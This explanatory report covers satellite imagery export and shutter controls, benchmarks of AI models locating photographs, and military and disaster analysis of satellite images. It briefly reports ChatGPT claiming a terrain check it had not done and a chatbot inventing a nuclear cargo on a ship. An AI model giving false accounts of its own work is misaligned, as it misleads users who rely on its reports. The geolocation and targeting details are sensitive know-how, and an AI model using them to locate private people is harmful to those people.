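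A shutter control order should cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. Officials should also consider milder steps than a ban, such as delaying the images, lowering their quality or restricting who receives them. The text sets no time limit for these orders, whereas a Tier 3 condition on a new type of radar has to end after three years unless a cabinet secretary asks for more time.

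A satellite company therefore has to be ready for an order at any time, with a contact person on call and the ability to encrypt its data to a set standard. NOAA can test whether the company could comply immediately. A government that can give orders may still prefer to make requests. Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), a legal analysis published by the military academy at West Point, contrasts the power to give orders with the 2026 limits on Middle East images, which companies decided to impose. It argues that such choices should not rest with companies alone.

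### A control on the analysis itself

Resolution limits apply to images, but on 6 January 2020 the Commerce Department also tried to control software that finds objects in them. It added an entry, 0D521, to its export control list, covering certain programs for training deep convolutional neural networks, which are AI models that learn to recognise objects in images from labelled examples. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020) calls this the first export control on dual-use goods explicitly aimed at a kind of AI software.

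A program needed a licence only if it met four criteria, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) lists:

- It had a graphical interface in which the user could mark objects in geospatial images or in point clouds, which are three-dimensional maps made of measured points. The marks gave the program examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
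- It made the examples of the object more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
- It trained the network on both kinds of example.
- It then used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

In a satellite image of an airfield, a parked fighter can point in any direction. A network trained only on fighters facing north may miss one facing east. One solution is to rotate all the examples to face the same way before training.

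Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only licence exception was for the US government's own use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said that such software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy might justify control. This is the standard wording for the category, and the bureau did not describe a particular threat. Even inside the United States, a company needed a licence to show the source code to a foreign employee on a work visa, including an employee who had written it. Canadians and permanent residents were exempt.

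But the rule left out most of what a foreign army would want. It didn't cover the know-how for building or using such programs, physical products that contained them, or services. An American company could keep the program at home, search a foreign customer's images for aircraft and send back the results without breaking this particular rule. A program controlled by typed commands didn't meet the first criterion because it had no graphical interface, and a finished detector with no training function didn't meet the third. The law firm WSGR advised that the rule probably didn't cover software that missed any one criterion, but probably did cover separate programs that met all four when used together.

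Akin Gump pointed out that the rule did not define "geospatial", which might cover only pictures from satellites and aircraft or might also include a phone video with GPS data in the file. Industry again argued that the technology was available abroad. The Internet Association (2020), which represented American internet companies, said the rule covered widely available tools with no link to national security and would help foreign developers overtake American ones.

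A control of this type lasts one year, and the bureau can renew it twice if the government has asked other countries to adopt the same control. The government took this proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common export controls for weapons and dual-use goods. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its discussions in 2021 were too short to settle the matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) gives these reasons for renewing the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022.

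The other members never agreed, and the control expired on 6 January 2023. The head of the bureau could have extended it by finding that national security or foreign policy required it, but did not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page, updated since August 2026, lists the control as expired. The official table of controls still prints the entry, with the end date in a separate column, which can mislead a hurried reader. Software of this kind is now in the general category for goods that the control list doesn't name, and exporters can send it to most countries without a licence.

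The bureau's notices don't include the number of licences officials refused, so nobody can tell from them whether the control kept a useful tool from anyone. The control did not stop MizarVision, a Chinese company that began in 2021, while the control was in force, and was labelling American aircraft by 2026. An agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement would not have bound the company, because China is not a member. Russia is a member and could have blocked an agreement, because the group decides by consensus.

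### What the limits delayed

NOAA acknowledges that the early limits largely protected national security, because American companies were often the only source of such images. The record on Israel and Ikonos supports this. The limits worked when few satellites existed, and a ten-year delay is valuable to an army, which can use the time to build shelters and change its habits. Limits can therefore work for a time, but they stop working once foreign suppliers offer similar images, and officials are slow to notice when that happens.

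NOAA's claim that limits encouraged foreign competitors is harder to test. The 1994 fact sheet described other countries' satellite programmes before the United States had any significant commercial limits, and American rules are rarely the reason governments seek spy satellites. Lifting the limits did not produce a rush of new American operators either. According to the licensing office's 2024 briefing, the number of companies with licences rose from 42 to 54 between 2020 and 2024, but the office was issuing fewer new licences. The officials listed the rule's effects on industry and national security as open questions.

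Opponents of limits also tend to overlook that an image for sale somewhere may not be for sale to everyone. Airbus says it obeys sanctions, so a sanctioned army can't simply order from its catalogue, and a rival's images are no substitute if they arrive a week later. These obstacles matter less for Iran, which had Chinese suppliers and control of a satellite, than for an armed group that no government wants to help. The tiers compare what the images are like and how often they come, but not which customers a foreign seller would accept.

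### Controlling speed and labels instead

Resolution is an odd thing to control now, because an image's age matters more than its sharpness for any target that can move. The most important improvement for aircraft was from about 2 m to 1 m, and foreign companies made it long ago. A limit of 0.3 m or 0.25 m today would mostly affect how clearly analysts can see the fittings on a fighter jet, or how clearly investigators can see a body in a street.

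The American rules can address speed, because an order can delay images and the tiers account for how often a system photographs a place. They barely cover labels. A system's tier depends on its "unenhanced data", meaning images before anyone interprets them or combines them with other information, and MizarVision's whole business is interpreting and combining. An American company that bought images, labelled every tanker aircraft and posted the result would not need a NOAA licence, because it would not operate a satellite. The limit on images of Israel does cover products made from a licensed company's images, but it restricts their sharpness, not what their labels say.

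Germany regulates satellite image sales order by order. Under its Satellite Data Security Act of 2007, a company selling data from an advanced German satellite has to check whether each request is sensitive, based on how much the image would reveal, what area it shows, how soon after collection the customer would get it, and who the customer is. The company needs a government permit to deliver a sensitive order. For example, it could sell a shipping firm an old image of a harbour without a permit, but would need one to sell a recent image of an airbase.

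Canada's Remote Sensing Space Systems Act, passed in 2005, is closer to shutter control. The foreign minister can order a licensed operator to interrupt or restrict its service if continuing would harm Canada's international relations, and the defence minister can do so to protect Canada's defence or its forces. Unlike the American rule, the Act has no exemption for satellites whose pictures are similar to those a foreign company sells. A Canadian order could therefore reach more satellites, though it would achieve little if customers moved to the foreign company.

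The German approach suits the problem better than a fixed resolution limit because it considers speed and the buyer as well as detail. But it works only if the seller knows who is really buying. Whoever ordered pictures of the airfield at Myrhorod before the 2022 strike presumably gave an innocent name, and a Russian officer using an intermediary could pass a German check the same way.

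## How accurately models locate photographs

In the larger tests published in the autumn of 2026, leading general AI models placed between a sixth and a quarter of ordinary photographs within 1 km of where they were taken. Researchers call this share street-level accuracy. Untrained people do much worse.

### From matching pictures to reasoning about them

The oldest method compares a new photograph with a collection of photographs whose locations are already recorded. A program turns each picture into a long list of numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists, then finds the stored picture with the closest list and copies its location. Raven, the police tool that matches a laundry room to a property listing, appears to work this way. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues,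 2025) dates the method to 2008. The method works well on landmarks, which thousands of people have photographed, but the collection has to be enormous to cover the world, and many places look alike.

Other programs treat the task as a multiple-choice question. Their designers divide the Earth into cells and use millions of photographs, each labelled with its cell, to train the program to give every cell a probability. The program answers with the centre of the most likely cell. A photograph taken at the edge of a cell 50 km across is at least 25 km from the answer, even when the program chooses the right cell. Smaller cells allow more precise answers, but each contains fewer training photographs. Designers often use small cells where photographs are plentiful and large ones elsewhere, which makes the program most precise in the places people photograph most.

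GeoCLIP, released in 2023, compares photographs directly with coordinates. It is trained on photographs paired with the latitude and longitude where each was taken. One part of the network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and another turns the coordinates into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar when the photograph and coordinates match, and less similar when they don't. To locate a new photograph, the program compares its list with the lists for a large set of coordinates and picks the closest. It can therefore suggest a place for which it has no stored photograph, though its suggestions will be less reliable for regions missing from its training data.

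General vision-language models mostly have no special training in locating photographs. They have learned from text and pictures covering much of the world, and they reason from clues much as a good GeoGuessr player does. Georgia Tech describes how Radu Casapu, a master's student who is very good at this, located a picture of a country road. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees like eucalyptus narrowed that to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly chose Galicia.

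A model with access to tools can also look things up. 澎湃新闻's *AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test by fact-checkers at a Chinese news site known in English as The Paper, describes how the open-source program Geo-Sleuth does this. The program reads any text in the picture and any data attached to the file, runs a reverse image search, and draws up a list of candidate places, which ordinary software ranks. It then analyzes the sun, shadows and skyline, and separately compares the photograph with satellite images and street imagery from Google and Baidu. The language model examines only the few best candidates. The user gets coordinates with a margin of error and a confidence rating.

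### Measuring a guess

Tests score each guess by its distance from the true place. Researchers calculate this with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere:

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here r is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the guess and the true place, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. Researchers then count how many guesses fall within fixed distances of the true place, usually 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km. They also report the median error, the distance within which half the guesses fall. The mean is a poor guide to a typical guess, because a single photograph placed on the wrong continent can add thousands of kilometres to the total error.

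Some tests use the GeoGuessr score, which Stanford researchers reconstructed in 2024 as roughly 5,000 × e^(−d/1,493), where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 2,000 km out still scores about 1,300 points. A guess 500 m out scores 4,998 and one 5 km out scores 4,983, so the score hardly shows whether a model found the right street. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100, on which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 m adds as many points as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

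### Models released in 2026

The largest of these tests comes from Anthropic, which makes some of the models. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes giving models 6,000 photographs from Flickr, without web search or other tools. The company balanced the photographs by continent and removed hopeless ones, such as extreme close-ups. The best model, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km, compared with 181 km for Opus 5.

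Anthropic concluded that models were approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photographs, but it didn't test people on the same pictures. Its human figures came from 458 GeoGuessr matches, in which the top 0.01 per cent of players had a median error of 151 km. Those players could look and move around in Street View scenes. The models worked from single still pictures, which covered much more varied subjects. The comparison makes it likely that Mythos Preview beats most enthusiasts, but doesn't show whether it beats the top players.

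*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on YFCC4k, a standard set of 4,536 Flickr photographs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the company's lighter models, placed 24.3 per cent of them within 1 km of the correct location. According to *SpotAgent* (2026), a matching method published in 2017 placed 2.3 per cent within that distance on the same set. Postma and Ramalho asked models for a single set of coordinates for each of 52 unpublished photographs, and Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best.

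| Test | Photographs | Model | Within 1 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 6,000 from Flickr | Mythos Preview | 23.7% |
| | | Opus 5 | 18.0% |
| | | Kimi K3 (free to download) | 16.7% |
| | | Sonnet 5 | 9.9% |
| Postma and Ramalho, October 2026 | 52 never published | Several models | At least 19% |
| Jiang and colleagues, November 2026 | 4,536 from Flickr | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% |
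| | | GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.2% |
| 澎湃新闻, November 2026 | 10 phone pictures | ChatGPT (free version) | 6 of 10 |

The last row stands out, but it rests on six successes in only ten pictures, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent. ChatGPT could also search the web, which the models in Anthropic's test could not. For a seaside picture from southern Chile, it noticed a pier and found a 2023 government decree listing a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. Search may well explain part of the gap, but the test was too small to prove it.

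Models do much better at naming the city than the street. In *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) left out pictures dominated by a famous landmark, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still named the right city for 51.3 per cent of the rest. The deciding clue was often something small at the edge of the picture. In one photograph, a floor sign in Khmer script showed that the place was in Cambodia.

Models also improve when they can look around. In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) placed models at 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities and let them turn, tilt the camera and walk down the road for up to eight steps. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 118 km with four fixed views and 5 km when it could explore. GPT-5 Mini's mean error, however, rose from 777 to 900 km, because exploring can also lead a model further from the right answer. Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate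 experience, using the same controls, had a median error of 996 km.

### What the 2025 tests measured

Most published tests date from 2025, and newer models have replaced nearly all the models they covered. The tests still show which photographs are hard to locate.

In June 2025 Bellingcat ran 500 tests of AI tools with 25 photographs, taken on every continent, and scored each answer from 0 to 10. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, and Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, beat most of the language models. Two months later Bellingcat repeated the comparison with 24 tools, leaving out five photographs it had since published. Google's AI Mode came first this time. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did clearly worse than o4-mini-high, the model it replaced, even in the version that cost €200 a month.

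Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models in August 2025 on four sets of pictures. In a set chosen to resemble social media posts, GPT-4.1 placed 61 per cent of the pictures within 1 km of where they were taken. It placed 19 per cent within that distance in a set of 3,000 Flickr pictures. On random street scenes from around the world, it placed 11.6 per cent within 100 km.

The figure of 61 per cent has alarmed privacy advocates, but about 85 per cent of the pictures in that set contained writing. A model can recognise or look up a shop name or a menu. The result is a fair warning to anyone who posts pictures of restaurants, but it is a poor estimate of how accurately models locate pictures without writing, such as one of a garden fence.

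### Test pictures the software had already seen

A model can locate a photograph without recognising the place if it has already seen the same photograph with its location attached. Test designers try to prevent this. The designers of OSV-5M, a large street-view test, kept every test image at least 1 km from any training image. *Pinpoint* (2026), a matching method, reported the best results yet on OSV-5M and treats the 1 km rule as good protection against models repeating locations they have already seen.

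Jiang and colleagues found that, despite the rule, 98 per cent of the test images in OSV-5M came from people who had also contributed images to the training data. In three other standard sets, the share was between 56 and 75 per cent. One person's pictures tend to come from the same camera and a few regions, and to reflect the same habits, so a program can locate a picture by recognising the photographer. The researchers did not test *Pinpoint*, but any method trained on the usual OSV-5M data could benefit in this way.

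GeoRanker finds similar pictures in a store and then ranks the candidate places. On YFCC4k it originally placed 32.7 per cent of pictures within 1 km, beating every other method, but its store contained 467 of the test pictures. When researchers removed those, along with random others to make the comparison fair, the score fell to 25.1 per cent. When they instead removed every picture by the test photographers, it fell to 12.1 per cent, half of what Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved without any store. Tests of a simpler matching program showed why. For 568 test pictures, the program's closest match was by the same photographer, and using the closest match by anyone else cut its success on those pictures from 78 per cent to 5 per cent.

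Locating a photograph by matching it to others from the same account counts as cheating in a test, but the method would also work in real life. Someone who once uploaded a thousand holiday pictures with location tags, and now posts without them, may be easier to find because of the old account. Scores corrected for this matching describe the risk to people who have left no such trail.

Changing the store didn't affect the scores of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't use it. They may still have seen the test pictures in training, because the Flickr pictures have been online for years and the companies don't publish what their models trained on. Two other results are reassuring. Anthropic repeated its test with pictures that appeared after its models' training ended, and got a similar spread of results. Postma and Ramalho's unpublished photographs gave street-level figures in the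 same range as the Flickr ones. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues also tested nine models on pictures from outside any public dataset, to avoid pictures the models might have seen in training.

Companies' own figures deserve more suspicion. The commercial service GeoSeer advertises that it places 67 per cent of the pictures in Im2GPS3k, a public test set, within 1 km. Jiang and colleagues found that only 198 photographers took the set's 2,997 pictures, so doing well on a few people's albums is enough to score very well overall. In 澎湃新闻's test, GeoSeer had the highest total on the GeoGuessr scale, which gives little extra credit for precision, but it was slightly less exact than ChatGPT on most pictures.

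### Confident mistakes and well-known places

One of Bellingcat's photographs showed a beach hotel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Most of the models in the June 2025 test recognised the Dutch coast, but many chose Scheveningen, a better-known resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. GPT-5 put the picture in France. Anthropic found the same kind of error in its 2026 test. Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town, but two weaker models were misled by a more famous pub of that name in New Zealand. One answered Wellington and the other settled on Melbourne.

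Mistakes like these are hard to predict from how difficult a picture looks. The fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 rated their ten pictures beforehand and thought the easiest was a Los Angeles street beside the Hall of Justice, with a legible bus stop sign, but Gemini put it in Japan. All six tools came within a kilometre on only one picture, taken in Spain, which the fact-checkers had rated moderately difficult.

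A model that starts with the wrong location seldom corrects itself. In Mukherjee and colleagues' test, errors stopped shrinking after about five steps and sometimes grew, and removing the limit on steps made no meaningful difference. Web search can make this worse. The Chinese fact-checkers observed that once a model settles on the wrong place, searching tends to turn up more material supporting it. For example, a search for any seaside town will find piers, promenades and hotels, which can seem to confirm a wrong guess.

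Models' explanations of their answers are also unreliable. ChatGPT's explanation included matching the terrain in Google Earth, but when the fact-checkers asked, it replied that it had not done so. Georgia Tech researchers found that models are nearly as accurate as the world's best players but struggle to explain how they reached an answer. This is a serious weakness for anyone who has to defend a location in public. Checkers can compare Casapu's signposts with other roads in Spain and Portugal, but an invented clue sends them looking for something that was never in the picture.

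Accuracy varies by region. Mukherjee and colleagues compared 46 cities in developed countries with 54 in developing ones, and found severe bias against the developing group in every leading model they examined. They note that earlier tests, including *From Pixels to Places* (2025), found a similar bias against non-Western places in GPT-4V and Gemini. The most likely cause is that there is less online material about these places for models to learn from. Tokyo, for example, appears in far more tagged pictures and travel articles than Butare in Rwanda.

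People who want to stay hidden are at more risk of being located from a photograph if they live in a big, rich and much-visited city. Much of what investigators document happens in places like Darfur or southern Venezuela, where models probably help least. People there may also be more likely to have a wrong guess published about them.

### Ten photographs of one person

A model's success rate on a single photograph understates what a whole account can reveal. If a model has a chance p of placing one photograph within 1 km, its chance of placing at least one of ten that accurately is 1 − (1 − p)^10. This is about 94 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, using its newest figure of p = 0.243, and about 85 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, with p = 0.172.

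The formula assumes that each photograph is an independent draw, which is usually false for one person's pictures. If all ten show the same quiet street with the same fence and trees, a model that can't recognise the street from one picture probably can't from the others, so the chance of at least one success stays close to 24 per cent. The chance also depends on how much accuracy varies between people. If half of all users live in places where a model locates 45 per cent of pictures, and half where it locates 4 per cent, the average is still about 24 per cent. At least one success in ten pictures is then almost certain for the first half, but the chance is only about a third for the second, which gives about two-thirds overall.

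The 94 per cent figure is most accurate for ten pictures from ten different trips, where a correct answer reveals an old holiday, and least accurate for ten pictures taken at home, which are the ones a stalker wants located. However, a model that examines all ten together can combine their clues, and the Street View test suggests that this could help a great deal.

Even when at least one guess is right, the user has to work out which. On average, Gemini 3.8 Flash would get two or three of the ten right, and nothing in the list of answers reliably identifies them. Agreement between guesses helps somewhat, but a misleading clue can also produce agreement. For example, the model might place two pictures of the Noordwijk Ferris wheel in Scheveningen. The user can compare each guess with street imagery, but a circle with a radius of 1 km contains about 3 square kilometres of streets to check.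 A former partner who already knows the city can quickly rule out most of the wrong answers.

### What a novice gains

The best evidence on beginners comes from *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 500 photographs around six Californian cities with their own phones and sorted most of them into three levels of risk. The lowest shows a recognisable person in a public place, the middle shows a home or its immediate surroundings without a person, and the highest shows both. They gave the photographs to 13 models and to 268 paid volunteers with less than six months' experience of locating photographs. The volunteers could search the internet. A guess counted as precise if it fell within 564 m of the true location, the distance that Californian law uses to define precise location.

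The volunteers managed this for 6.0 per cent of the pictures, GPT-5 for 17.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.7 per cent. A beginner who copied GPT-5's answer would therefore have succeeded about three times as often as one working alone. GPT-5's median error was about 4 km on the pictures for which it gave a usable address, compared with 37 km for the volunteers. Asking GPT-5 for three guesses raised its share to 22.0 per cent.

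That doesn't quite measure uplift, because nobody tested beginners working with a model. They might do better than the model by rejecting silly answers, or worse by trusting their own hunches. The closest test had one model pick out clues and pass them to another, which raised the share of precise answers by about 6 percentage points on pictures that the two models tested could already answer. A person might help in the same way by saying what kind of shop or sign to look at. Paid volunteers may also try less hard than someone with a grudge.

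Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points from the lowest risk level to the middle one, and by another 3 at the highest, so pictures of homes were harder to locate than pictures of people in public. The researchers also made a set of pictures in which the clues appeared only in reflections, after the case of the singer whose stalker studied the reflections in her eyes. Models gave a precise location for 3.5 per cent of those. The models were from 2025, and newer ones have probably improved on all these figures.

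### What an investigator and an agency gain

Willison (2025) quotes Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat comparing the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one. The job is the same but faster, and a person still has to check the result. In Taylor's search in Brussels, a model could have shortened the slow part, finding the right few streets.

If a guess takes five minutes to check and is useful a quarter of the time, and a search by hand takes two hours, a model could save an investigator like Taylor roughly 25 minutes per picture on average. The investigator would spend five minutes checking every guess but avoid a two-hour search on one picture in four. The saving may be larger, because a guess in the wrong district can still be in the right city. But a model would save a skilled person little time on easy pictures, and there is no good evidence that it would help with very hard ones,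 such as finding the camp from the Buk video.

Investigators also need more precision than these tests measure. A guess 800 m off counts as a success in the table, but Bellingcat would have to identify the actual building before publishing. Postma and Ramalho found no model close to perfect at finding the exact spot, although the best ones narrowed down an area faster than a person could under some conditions. *A Decade of PhotoMappers* (2026), a study of volunteers who have spent ten years locating disaster photographs, recommends using software to sort the pictures and suggest places, and people to resolve ambiguous cases and confirm anything with serious consequences.

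An intelligence agency already has experts, so a model would mainly help it locate more photographs. At Taylor's pace, a thousand photographs would take one analyst about a year of full-time work. A model could go through them very quickly and, at the rates in the table, place about 240 within 1 km. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysts protects most people from intelligence agencies more than secrecy does, because agencies can already get far more data than their staff can examine. The argument is plausible and applies equally to a police force with a backlog of seized phones, but Anthropic did not directly measure how much models help.

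Locating photographs for military targeting is harder, because an estimate that is off by 1 km is too imprecise for aiming at a building. Anthropic notes that its tests resemble searching for people in large cities more than locating a position on a thinly populated battlefield in near real time. Open farmland has few shop signs to identify it, and models have been trained on the fewest pictures of such places.

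## How well models read satellite images, and how armies use them

A satellite image comes with its coordinates, so the hard part is finding objects in it. An image of a 10 km square at 0.3 m resolution has about 1.1 billion pixels. A truck-mounted missile launcher 10 m long and 3 m wide fills about 330 of them.

### Detectors, comparisons and general models

The usual tool for reading satellite images is a detector, a neural network trained on overhead images in which people have outlined and named the objects. It marks each suspected aircraft or building in a new image and gives it a confidence score. The user sets a minimum score and ignores marks below it. A lower minimum catches more real objects but lets through more false detections.

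Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery*, built a system called SIREN that counts damaged buildings and blocked roads after disasters. Because the detector did poorly on small buildings, the researchers enlarged parts of the image and ran it again. This improved the counts in crowded districts but made them worse in sparse ones, probably because a second pass over mostly empty ground gives the detector more chances to be wrong. The researchers then enlarged only the areas where the first pass had found many buildings.

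SIREN assesses damage by comparing satellite images from before and after a disaster. It outlines the buildings in the earlier image so that rubble doesn't distort the outlines. A second network then receives numerical descriptions of each building before and after the disaster, and the difference between them. The two images have to line up, or roofs will seem to have moved. For some disasters, the researchers had to shift one image to match the other, and they allowed corrections of up to 100 pixels, or about 30 m. Longer shadows, a new season or a different camera angle can also look like change.

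Labelling images by hand is slow, so many developers start with a foundation model, a large network pretrained on an archive of satellite images. They often hide patches of each image and train the network to fill them in, which teaches it what fields, rivers and suburbs normally look like. The network then needs far fewer labelled examples to learn a new task. Prithvi, which IBM and NASA released in 2023, was trained this way on images with 30 m pixels. Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations (2025) condenses a year of data from several satellites into 64 numbers for each 10 m square of land, and a user can look for squares whose numbers resemble those of a known mine, for example. Both models are too coarse to find a fighter jet, and AlphaEarth's yearly summaries are also poorly suited to a jet that may be parked somewhere for only a day.

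General vision-language models can answer a question about one or two satellite images without special training. An AI agent can also search a catalogue, order a new picture, run a detector, compare the result with last month's and write a report. Errors add up across these steps. If each of the five works 95 per cent of the time and a mistake at any of them spoils the report, about 77 per cent of the agent's reports will be right.

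SIREN limits this problem by recording every step. A language model can turn a question into a short program built from a fixed list of operations, such as selecting the destroyed buildings and removing those near an intact one, and the user can inspect which buildings each operation selected. The researchers wrote the programs by hand for their accuracy tests, so those tests don't show how often the language model would misread a question. Reports that a language model writes freely are riskier. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions an American special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapon parts on a Chinese-flagged ship, and the US military nearly boarded the ship.

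### Small, rotated and hidden objects

In most photographs a car is the right way up, but objects in overhead images can face any direction. Developers therefore either rotate their training examples to face the same way, as the software that the US put under export controls in 2020 did, or train on rotated and flipped copies. From above, a bus, a fuel tanker and a launcher under a tarpaulin can also all look like pale rectangles of about the same size.

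Many general models also lose detail because they shrink large images before processing them. If a model reduces a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, a launcher 33 pixels long shrinks to about eight. Cutting the picture into tiles and asking the model about each one avoids this but takes many more queries.

Camouflage and decoys also cause detection errors. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. That figure is for drones, which fly much closer to their targets than satellites do. Decoys cause false detections. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine was drawing Russian cruise missiles with wooden copies of American rocket launchers. A detector trained to recognise launchers by their appearance can also mark a good copy as one, and exposing the copy takes other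 evidence, such as heat, radio signals or movement.

Sharpening software can make these problems worse. Programs that turn a coarse image into a fine one learn from pairs of pictures of the same place, then fill in new images with similar detail. To sharpen a free 10 m image to 0.3 m, a program would have to produce about 1,100 pixels from each one the satellite measured. The result can look like a sharp photograph of an airfield but show aircraft that were never there. Software that combines many real passes over the same place can recover some true detail, but only of things that didn't move between passes. An investigator can use a sharpened image to decide where to buy a real one, but shouldn't publish it as evidence.

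### Test results from 2026

Gupta and colleagues tested SIREN on 1,927 pairs of images from 15 disasters, each pair covering a square about 820 m wide at 0.8 m resolution. They compared it with four pretrained satellite models, which they trained separately for each question, and with two general models, neither of which was its maker's strongest. The table shows the average counting error per pair of images for SIREN, the best pretrained model and the two general models.

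| Method | Damaged buildings | Destroyed buildings | Blocked road segments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIREN | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| SatlasPretrain (pretrained) | 3.1 | 1.3 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| Always answering zero | 9.3 | 3.3 | 0.73 |

The last row shows the error from always answering zero, which equals the average true count. Scenes had 9.3 damaged buildings on average, so SIREN's count was off by about a third of that and Claude's by half. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on roads than a program that always answers zero. Claude had no training for the task, but on roads it came close to SIREN and beat all four pretrained models.

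An error of a third is large for one neighbourhood, but over a whole city the errors may partly cancel if the system overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. If it always misses the same kind of house, adding more scenes won't help. The researchers also tested SIREN and the pretrained models, without retraining, on Hurricane Ian and two Los Angeles fires. SIREN made the smallest errors each time, though its lead over the next best model ranged from 8 to 44 per cent. None of the disasters was a war, and a shell that goes through a roof and guts the rooms below leaves a different mark from a flood or a fire, so these results may not hold in a bombed town.

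General models are better at noticing change than at counting objects or marking where they are. In *RRS-10K* (2026), a test on unusual satellite images, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 94 out of 100 for identifying changes, 59 for counting objects and 50 for marking where an object was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 37 for counting and 26 for marking. Gemini 3 Flash scored 59 for counting but zero for marking, which may have more to do with how it wrote its coordinates than with whether it could find objects. These models are all older than the two in the table, but newer models don't always do better. The much older GPT-4o slightly beat GPT-5.4 at counting. *OmniEarth* (2026), which tested 19 models on 28 kinds of task using 9,295 images, also found that they still had trouble with fine detail.

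Few published tests compare people and software on the same satellite images. Gupta and colleagues didn't ask analysts to count the objects in their scenes, so the error of a third can't be compared with a human error rate. The best-known comparison comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, the data showed the military's Maven software identifying objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Models have improved a great deal since then.

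### A hundred launchers in a million tiles

An accuracy figure alone doesn't tell a user how many of a detector's finds are real. That also depends on how rare the object is. Suppose an analyst cuts a region into a million tiles, of which 100 contain a launcher. If each tile is 100 m wide, the region is about the size of Lebanon. The detector finds 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the empty tiles:

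- launchers found: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in 106 of the tiles this detector flags contains a launcher. It still classifies about 99 per cent of all tiles correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99 per cent correctly.

A newsroom could work with these numbers. At a minute per tile, one person could check all 10,095 flags in about 168 hours, or a little over four working weeks, and confirm 95 launchers without looking through a million tiles. The New York Times did something similar with craters in Gaza, where the task was easier because craters were common and about one candidate in eight counted. Like the crater count, the launcher count would be a minimum, because the detector missed five launchers.

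An army looking for launchers that may drive off within the hour would need 168 analysts to check the same flags in time. If it fired at every flag without checking, about 99 strikes in 100 would hit something other than a launcher. The detector would have to flag no more than about one empty tile in 10,500 for even half its flags to be real, a false-alarm rate more than 100 times lower.

A sensible army would not search a whole country this way. It could look only where launchers are likely to be, or run a second, independent check on the flagged tiles, for example with radar. If intelligence reports narrow the search to 10,000 tiles that hold the same 100 launchers, the detector still finds 95 but raises only 99 false alarms. A second check as good as the detector, applied to the tiles flagged across the whole country, would leave about 90 launchers and 100 false alarms. But that calculation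 works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a metal decoy of the right shape may fool both. Narrowing the search misses any launchers outside the chosen area, and any mistake in the intelligence reports carries over into the list of targets.

### Maven

The US military's main system for this work began in 2017 as Project Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite images for the Pentagon, took over the imagery part in January 2023, according to its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Maven's vision models find and identify objects in images and video. Soldiers mostly use them through the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Maven Smart System also merged radar signals, satellite and drone pictures and electronic communications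 into one map of enemy positions, picked out the unit best placed to hit each target, and proposed the weapon and the direction of attack.

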